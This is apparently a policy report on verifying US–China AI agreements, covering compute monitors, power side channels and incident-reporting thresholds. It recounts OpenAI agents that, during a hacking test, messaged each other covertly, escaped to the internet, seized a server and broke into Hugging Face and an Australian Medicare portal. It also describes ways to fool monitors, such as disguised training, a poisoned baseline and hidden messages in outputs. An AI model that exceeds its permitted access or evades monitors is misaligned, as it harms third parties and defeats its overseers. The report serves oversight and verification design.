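The same arithmetic applies to re-running. If an owner divides a run of 10²⁷ operations into 100,000 segments and fakes 1% of them, inspectors need to repeat 299 segments to have a 95% chance of finding a fake. That is 0.3% of the run, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Repeating them would take 3,000 chips a month, so a trusted cluster for frontier models would fill a sizeable computer room.

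### Six layers of evidence

No method is reliable enough for two rivals to depend on it alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research institute, and four co-authors, proposes six layers of evidence. Ideally, each could detect a large violation even if all the others failed. The paper draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts.

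| Layer | What inspectors learn | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record of what each chip ran | Exists in part, but not secure enough | The owner or manufacturer may be able to break it |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Complex to install and analyse |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | Laboratory prototypes | Imprecise |
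| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can find | In use now | Hard to show to other countries |

The three technical layers are the least ready. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably get around them until there is much more research. Their study covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months. Ordinary inspections are further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

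The cost depends mostly on whether existing chips must be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that now exist would cost about $600 billion. Separate sensors are much cheaper per chip, but a precise system might need one for every chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. One per rack would be enough if the two sides accepted larger errors. By comparison, research on the secure processors described below received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

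### Secure processors

The most ambitious technical proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could keep a running total of the work and combine it with totals from other chips. It could then sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁷ operations to train" without giving the exact figure. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign statements.

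The same device could also enforce a rule by refusing to run a forbidden job. This is useful against smugglers, but a government that controlled the rules could switch off its rival's data centres in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues suggest that any change could require approval from several states. A device that only reports would probably be much easier for Beijing and Washington to accept.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes options ranging from parts built into new chips to retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software alone. Retrofitting would avoid much of the cost of replacing hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules.

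The security record of similar technology is worrying. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification, and a state would have far more resources. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024 alone. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. One advantage of a separate processor is that its designers can put security before speed.

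### Network monitoring

Inspectors can also tap the cables inside a data centre. Training requires much more communication between chips than answering users does, so the traffic could reveal a great deal about what the chips were used for. But the fastest connections are often built into the same hardware as the chips, and tapping all of them would require a new hardware design.

Cankaya and colleagues would start at the building's outer connections, with a gateway device that fingerprints all data entering or leaving. The owner stores the original data. Later, inspectors can pick some fingerprints at random and ask the owner to reproduce the matching data in a protected facility. If an answer supposedly came from a declared model, re-running that model should produce the same answer.

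The gateway also has to block hidden messages. A cheater could encode information in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their labels, so the gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the labels with random numbers. Both governments contribute to these numbers, so neither can hide a message in them.

Model answers are a much larger leak, because several words are often equally good and the choice between them can carry a message. If inspectors cannot reproduce answers exactly, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity would then leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Solving the rounding problem with software that always gives the same result could prevent most of this leakage.

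The device would make it hard to remove a forbidden model from the building, but it would not stop anyone from training one there. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Power monitoring

In 2026, researchers made the most practical progress in measuring power use. At the end of a training step, the chip briefly draws less power while it updates the model's weights. Answering a question involves no such update.

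In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, using readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature. But the owner's software reports those readings and could falsify them. When training was disguised, detection fell to 43% in the hardest case.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 so that they did not have to rely on the owner's software. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of these recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. The program detected three of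 the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not been trained on the disguise it was tested on.

In the fourth disguise, the cheater trains only a small add-on to the model and mixes these updates with ordinary answers. Detection fell to 48–88%, then rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the dip in power. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheater would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time, which would make the operation easier to notice in other ways.

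Programs like these need examples of cheating to learn from. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs only examples of the declared work. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 while it did only that work, and the method then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It found all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary answers, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

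That is a good result for one chip, but the same rate at a site with 320,000 chips would mean about 36,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need far more reliable alarms, or would have to ignore isolated ones and look for many chips behaving strangely at once. Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip did undeclared work, which might be something like weather forecasting. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation.

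The first recording is a more serious weak point because the owner controls the chip at the time. Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of supposedly clean recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed the hidden training that was hardest to detect, and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors need to watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with well-disguised training of their own.

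These experiments used small models on single chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* covers whole data centres, but its power readings came from a simulation. Nobody has yet shown that the method works at a real frontier data centre.

Measuring how much a chip computed is harder than recognising what kind of work it did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' full capacity for the declared type of calculation. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use numbers with fewer bits, which chips process faster and with less energy. The 116% figure is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule designed to evade power monitoring did hide at least 41%.

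When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. A large country could still hide a lot of computation within that limit. If the figure held for a million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the undetected work could reach 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations a year, almost twice the cap. Capacity scattered in such small pieces would be hard to use. Still, a power meter cannot enforce a compute cap by itself, and inspectors would also need to recognise training when it happens.

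### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

People can report things that sensors miss, and a reporting programme needs little new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%.

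The independence is doubtful, because a government that imprisons one informant frightens the others. The regular interviews that Wasil and colleagues suggest would make it harder to tell who had talked. Employees could also be shown what their company had declared, since an engineer may know that the cluster ran for three months in spring but not that the company declared only one.

Both governments will worry about espionage during these conversations, so an agreed list of questions would help. Inspectors could ask "Did any run last longer than the record shows?" but not "How does the model work?" AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and companies may need fewer people as it takes over more engineering. The layers of verification that rely on personnel are therefore probably strongest now, while the technical layers are weakest.

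### How rivals built measuring tools together

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests. In 1974 they agreed to limit such tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they could not agree on how to measure them. The United States favoured burying a cable near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable from one end, and the speed of the crushing indicates the size of the blast. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers, which measure the shaking of the ground and can be placed far away.

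In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Both sides tried their methods on the same explosions, which gave them shared data to debate. The two countries signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. American and Chinese experts could follow the same order, testing the instruments together before deciding which ones belong in an agreement.

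Inspecting warheads is closer to the problem of inspecting model weights. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but measuring its radiation reveals details of its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that take this measurement behind an "information barrier", where a sealed computer analyses the radiation and shows only a green or red light. Some devices of this kind check for general properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a reference warhead, called a template.

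Both designs have AI equivalents. A trusted cluster that reports only "under the cap" or "over the cap" checks a property. Kimpson's recording of the declared work is a template, and he points out that, as with its counterpart, somebody has to prove that the template is genuine.

The warhead devices worked in demonstrations, but no treaty has used them to confirm warheads, partly because each side suspected that the other could tamper with the sealed computer. American and Chinese experts would face the same problem next.

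### Equipment that neither side trusts

Operators of a Chinese data centre would not want an American device on their power cables because it might steal secrets or damage the chips, and American inspectors would not trust a Chinese device because it could be built to report falsely that nothing was wrong. Researchers have proposed three ways around this problem.

The two sides could agree on one open design for a monitoring device, keep it as simple as possible, and supervise the manufacture together. Dismantling a random sample would then deter tampering. Suppose they build 100 devices, and the Chinese side picks 50 at random to take apart before it installs the rest. If ten of the 100 contained a hidden transmitter, the chance that all ten would escape inspection is about 0.06%. A single altered device would escape half the time, so one device alone must not be able to do much harm. This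 approach suits a simple instrument such as a power probe better than an advanced processor.

**Duplicate devices.** Each side can also measure the same thing with its own equipment. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a passive piece of glass splits the light in a fibre-optic cable so that both governments receive the same signal. The owner can check that only fingerprints go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that nobody changed them on the way, without either having to trust the other's processor. Two power probes on one cable would work similarly. But if the readings disagree, neither side can tell from the duplicates alone which one is wrong, so the agreement needs a procedure for replacing and examining both.

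**Re-running in a neutral facility.** Baker and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for a trusted cluster between the inspectors and the owner. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they can trust the result. The owner controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches everyone who leaves, so no weights get out. A third country could host the building. The inspectors may still need the owner's type of chip to reproduce the work, and that chip might contain a hidden flaw that falsifies results. To check for this, they could repeat part of the work on another manufacturer's chip and accept small rounding differences.

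These methods work best together, but all of them require a government to let foreign specialists near important computers. A test site avoids this problem because it contains nothing worth stealing.

### What experts could test together now

The following trials need only public models and a small amount of hardware. Universities or other Track 2 groups could start them without waiting for an agreement.

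- **Hide and detect.** An American and a Chinese team each attach a probe to a chip that both can legally own, such as an H200. One team hides training among ordinary answers, the other tries to find it, and then they swap roles. If the detecting team finds all of 299 independent hidden episodes, both sides can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 99% of similar ones. They should publish false alarms per hour as well. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have released their recordings, so the teams can practise before they buy anything.
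- **Repeat a training run.** Each team trains a small open model and gives the other the full record, with a few segments secretly falsified. The other team re-runs a random selection, first on the same type of chip and then on a different one. The results would show how large a tolerance honest rounding requires and whether the falsified segments exceed it.
- **Build the gateway.** One server that answers questions, one gateway and one server for re-running are enough for a first version. Each side would bring its own fingerprinting device and try to smuggle a message past the other's.
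- **Rehearse an inspection.** A host lists 10,000 chips in a university cluster or a warehouse of retired hardware, and a referee secretly gives 100 of them false serial numbers. Inspectors check 299 at random and record how long each check takes, what they learned that they should not have, and which instructions caused arguments.

The teams will discover new ways to cheat, and publishing them would help both designers and cheaters. Baker and colleagues suggest making some checks public for everyone to examine and keeping others secret. In a joint trial, the two sides could share every attack on the common equipment with each other and publish it only after the designers have had time to fix the flaw. Each government could still develop its own additional checks.

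## Deciding which AI incidents to report

Two governments can warn each other about AI incidents without first agreeing on a limit, whereas inspectors and sensors are useful only after they have agreed on one. The US and China have already agreed to set up a channel for these warnings, but they have not said which incidents it covers. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

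### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing goes on all the time and in every direction. Companies, researchers and governments tell each other about new attacks or worrying abilities before anything has gone wrong.
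- Incident reporting starts with a particular event that meets a definition. A company sends a formal notice to an authority, usually because the law requires it and within a deadline.
- Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, often before anyone knows the cause.

A notification from Washington to Beijing most resembles incident reporting and depends on it, because a government can only notify another about incidents it has heard of.

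The Forum warns that broad definitions make serious events hard to find among trivial ones, and that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must state the cause before they know it. It also thinks companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions and long deadlines. They have shared information with each other under a voluntary agreement since March 2025, but no Chinese developer belongs to the Forum.

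### What existing rules count as an incident

The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, even indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not is an "AI hazard". The framework has 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory. It standardises the contents of reports but does not specify when to file them or who should receive them.

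The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents", such as a death or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 sets out this duty for high-risk systems, for example in medicine or policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

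California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Inside Global Tech (2025) lists:

- Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

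A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. The first three categories therefore apply only after somebody has been hurt or a disaster has begun.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, found many similarities between the two, but New York's bill had a lower threshold for reporting. The bill covered a model acting on its own initiative or a theft of weights, even without injuries, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December, subject to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, and reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

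China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The plan is for officials, and companies' duties come from other rules. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI have had to report illegal content, but with no fixed deadline. Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 set deadlines in hours, but they cover AI only when it is involved in a network incident of a certain size, such as a leak of a million people's personal data.

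Karson and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, wrote the only definition here intended for US–China use. It covers a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Gradual problems, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate, do not count.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
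|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Nobody in particular | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU code for general-purpose models | AI Office | 2–15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger to life | Police or another public safety agency | 24 hours |
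| New York, bill of June 2025 | Attorney general and homeland security division | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; provincial internet regulator for most other companies | 1 hour; 4 hours |
| IAPS proposal | The other government | None, because it is voluntary |

Under both American laws, reports go to a state government, but only the federal government can warn China. A channel between the two countries would therefore need a rule for passing reports from California or New York to the federal government.

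### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the agents went looking for the answers online. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** A team at OpenAI notices that agents are leaving each other messages and have reached the internet without permission.
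- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal server. They take it offline, and hacking tests resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents get out to the internet again, by a new route.
- **11–13 July:** They break into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** Another alarm goes off at OpenAI.
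- **20 July:** OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system was responsible, that the company had informed law enforcement, and that it did not know which model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

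The two companies' accounts mostly agree. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face says the attack began on 9 July and counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI dates the first successful break-in two days later, so Hugging Face's date may include the preparation before it. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had entered four accounts on other services.

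### Would it have counted?

The table applies each definition as if it had been in force and covered the companies involved. For the AI rules, the reporting period starts on 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

| Rule | Did the intrusion count? | Who would have known, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Probably an incident, because of the harm to property; the events of 5 July were at least a hazard | No recipient or date |
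| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, since a hacking test is not a listed high-risk use | Nobody |
| EU code | Probably, if it reaches models in internal testing | AI Office, 25 July |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | Emergency office, 4 August, if it had counted |
| New York, bill of June 2025 | Probably | Two state offices, 23 July |
| China, cybersecurity rules | Only if the damage was large enough | Provincial regulator, within four hours of the victim's discovery |
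| IAPS proposal | Doubtful | The Chinese government, no date |

The California result surprised many people. LawAI concluded that three of the four categories clearly did not apply. The fourth covers deception, except during a test designed to bring it out. This test was designed to bring out hacking, so the exception might not have applied, but the deception would still have counted only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An official from the emergency office told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

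Whether the attack meets the IAPS definition depends on the day it is judged. On 12 July, hundreds of agents of unknown origin were moving through a platform used by developers worldwide, including Z.ai in China. An official who knew this could reasonably have called for an urgent, large-scale response. By 20 July, the attack was over and two companies were cleaning up. A definition for the channel should say whether to judge an event by how it looked at the time or by how it ended. Judging it by how it looked at the time is better for warnings, because officials have to decide before they know the outcome.

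Chinese cybersecurity rules require the victim to report an incident, whereas American AI laws require the developer to report it. In this case, the victim knew of the incident roughly a week before the developer but did not know whose agents were responsible. If American agents broke into a Chinese platform, Beijing would probably see the damage first, while the logs explaining it would be held by a company in California. The channel therefore has to allow questions as well as warnings.

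A rule that covered near misses might have helped more than a faster deadline. If OpenAI had been required to report the server takeover of 5 July within 72 hours, it would have had to tell someone by 8 July, three days before the break-in. But this assumes the company would have recognised the takeover as a near miss. OpenAI wrote in its own report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to each other meant.

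### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled a smaller incident much more slowly. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of Australia's public health insurance system. It read some internal files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff first checked almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. Prime Minister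 Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. This may be partly because Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly and nobody in Australia had noticed anything. No rule in the table clearly required faster notice. The harm was too small to meet California's rule or the IAPS definition, and even the New York bill would have required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

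Suppose the portal had belonged to China's health ministry. Chinese investigators would have found an American company's agent on a state server, along with test files it had created, and heard nothing from Washington for almost three months. They could easily have taken it for espionage, which is the sort of misunderstanding a US–China channel should prevent. But because the damage would have been just as slight, a threshold based only on harm would not have triggered a report.

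### The choices in a threshold

Warnings sent only after an AI incident has caused harm are easy to justify but often come too late to be useful. Reporting every near miss would cover a vast number of events and reveal more about how each country's laboratories work. A workable compromise is to send an immediate warning about a near miss only if the danger is continuing or could soon recur in the other country. The two sides could discuss other near misses at ordinary meetings, which would count as information sharing as the Forum defines it.

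**Cross-border effect.** A rule covering only events that reach the other country would exclude the Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A wider rule would also cover events that could happen there. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program for managing software packages, and a Chinese laboratory could be using the same program. But describing such a flaw before the software's maker had fixed it would also show attackers how to exploit it, so the first notice should disclose only that a flaw exists and when a fix is due.

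A reporting rule could define loss of control as an AI system gaining access to outside systems without its operator's authorisation. Both OpenAI cases meet this definition. It is narrower and easier to check than the phrase "loss of control", which suggests a machine that nobody can switch off, and that almost never happens. The rule could also cover systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves.

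**Stolen weights.** California requires a report only after a theft of model weights has caused death or injury, by which time thousands of people may have copies. Governments should report theft by criminals or terrorists through the channel as soon as they believe it has happened, if the model is dangerous enough. Reporting a theft also tells the rival country that there are stolen weights it could try to find. The reporting country could limit the notice to what the model can do, and would be unlikely to send one if it suspected the rival of the theft.

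**Misuse by non-state groups.** Nearly every scam now involves some AI, so the reporting rule needs a severity threshold. The common red-teaming standard could supply one. For example, an attack could qualify if a model helped a beginner complete a step that normally needs a specialist. Police will sometimes want to delay a warning to protect an investigation, and the agreement should let them do so for a limited time.

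**Military and state-run events.** Karson and Koh propose a channel for shared risks and would leave clearly hostile acts attributed to a state to other mechanisms. This is sensible, since neither government will report its own intelligence operations. But attribution takes time, and on 16 July Hugging Face didn't know whether it faced a criminal, a state or a laboratory accident. The exclusion should apply only when a government already knows that a state was responsible, and the text should say that a warning is not an admission of fault. An accident with a military AI system may be the most dangerous case, and it may fall outside both channels if the militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication does not mention AI.

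A definition that made these choices might read:

"Each government will notify the other when it learns of an AI incident that has caused or could soon cause serious harm in the other country, or that could appear there to be a deliberate attack. An AI incident is one in which an AI system under the notifying government's jurisdiction has gained unauthorised access to outside systems, resisted shutdown or malfunctioned, or in which a non-state group has stolen or misused such a system."

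The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have counted while it was happening, because the platform has users in China. The Australian breach would not have counted, but the same breach at a Chinese ministry would. In New York, the Americans proposed a threshold with shorter wording, a threat to national security, but each government would decide for itself what threatens the other's security.

### The cost of a low threshold

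Someone has to screen events before a government sends a warning. Suppose companies flag 10,000 events a year, of which 1 in 100 is serious, and the screeners catch 95% of the serious ones but wrongly pass on 5% of the rest as serious. These figures are invented, but few real screening systems are much more accurate.

Of the 100 serious events, 95 lead to warnings. So do 5% of the 9,900 others, which is 495. The share of warnings that are real is

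95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16.

Harmless events are so much more common that only about 16% of the warnings would be real, even though the screeners are right 95% of the time. Beijing would receive more than 11 warnings a week, fewer than two of them real, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

| Change | Real warnings | False warnings | Share that are real | Serious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
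| None | 95 | 495 | 16% | 5 |
| Screeners wrongly pass 1% instead of 5% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 5 |
| Stricter definition: 1,000 flagged events, the same 100 serious | 95 | 45 | 68% | 5 |
| A second, independent screening | 90 | 25 | 78% | 10 |

The stricter definition improves the ratio more than the better screeners do, but the table assumes that it removes only harmless events. In practice it would also exclude some serious ones. The second screening has the best ratio, but it misses twice as many serious events and takes time. For events that could kill many people within hours, a government may prefer to skip it and mark the warning as unconfirmed. A second screening would also help less if both screeners tended to make the same mistakes.

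Including near misses would greatly increase the number of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites an estimate from healthcare that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that rate, two harmful AI incidents a year would come with about 600 near misses. A yearly summary of these would be valuable, but sending each one as an urgent message would overwhelm the recipients.

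### What companies do not tell governments

None of this helps if the government doesn't know about the incident. Sometimes the company doesn't know either. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months late, and only because it was re-examining old runs. In other cases the company knows, but the law doesn't require a report. California makes large developers submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, through the same Cal OES portal that takes incident reports, but these summaries assess possible harms and can't replace reports of actual incidents.

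Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and blamed the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may be justified, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI was sued after publishing a detailed account of its own failures. Chinese developers report to the regulator that approves their services, which discourages them from being frank.

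Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Karson and Koh consider domestic reporting weak in both countries but would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for better systems could take too long. For now, each side should be slow to treat the other's silence as concealment. The duty to notify should start when the government learns of an event, as in the definition above.

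Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely works well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. The law usually requires reports of severe harm, while reports of near misses tend to be voluntary. Both kinds of report often go into the same system.

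Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and which removes their names. The regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so the design alone does not guarantee success. AI companies compete more fiercely than airlines over safety-related knowledge, so they may respond more like the railway companies.

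Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule on reporting stolen model weights could have the same loophole if it exempted encrypted files.

The study doesn't fully fit this purpose because all its cases are American and it mainly covers accidents and rights violations, not break-ins. The Hugging Face intrusion, however, was both an accident and a break-in. The study's most useful suggestion is a two-stage report, in which a company sends a few lines soon after discovering a severe incident and adds the cause later. This also answers the Forum's objection to short deadlines. If the first report had been due within 24 hours, the US government could have known about OpenAI's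 role by 21 July, without waiting for the technical report.

In the United States, CAISI could collect reports of near misses, as NASA does for aviation, since it already works with the main developers and cannot fine them. In China, a research body such as CAICT would be a better choice than the internet regulator. For severe incidents, federal law needs to require companies to report. California has prepared for such a requirement. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, SB 53 lets the state's emergency office designate federal rules at least as strict as its own for companies to follow instead. A company could then send one report to Washington rather than several to the states.

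## Setting up and running a channel for incident warnings

Once the two governments have agreed which AI incidents require a warning, each needs an office that can send one and an office that will answer. Making sure that someone answers is harder. Washington and Beijing have had a direct line since 1998 and a military one since 2008, but in several crises nobody in Beijing answered.

### The record of earlier channels

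| Channel | How it works | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Washington hotline, 1998 | Calls between leaders | No answer after the 1999 embassy bombing or the 2001 aircraft collision |
| Defense Telephone Link, 2008 | Calls between defence officials, with 48 hours' notice | Reportedly helped in 2020; dormant in the crises of 2022 and 2023 |
| Military maritime consultations, 1998 | Regular meetings of officers about safety at sea and in the air | Long-lived, but China cancelled them in 2022 and they resumed only in 2024 |
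| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Short written messages in fixed formats, day and night | Outlived the Soviet Union; traffic fell when Russia suspended a treaty in 2023 |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Duty to tell affected countries and the IAEA | Both countries belong; no state admitted to a radioactive cloud over Europe in 2017 |

The 1999 case is the closest to the situations an AI channel is meant for. American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Washington urgently needed to explain this, but US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two years later, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, a call on the hotline again went unanswered.

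The later failures were more deliberate. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China retaliated by cancelling several military talks related to the defence line. It did not formally suspend the line, but the cancellations made it "effectively unusable", according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who wrote the IAPS definition of an AI incident. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call between defence chiefs and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

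In at least one apparent success, American officials reportedly used the defence line to reassure China during a war scare in 2020. Ruhl (2024) notes this in a Lawfare article, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, which proposes either a new line for AI or an addition to the existing ones. He explains that the record is hard to judge because most such calls are secret and nobody can know how a crisis would have gone without the hotline. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and catastrophic risk, reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion about how much they help.

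Unlike a hotline, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle routine messages. Their staff exchange notices that arms control agreements require, such as the date of a missile test. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices under the New START treaty alone. The staff therefore use the equipment all the time, and a message does not signal a crisis.

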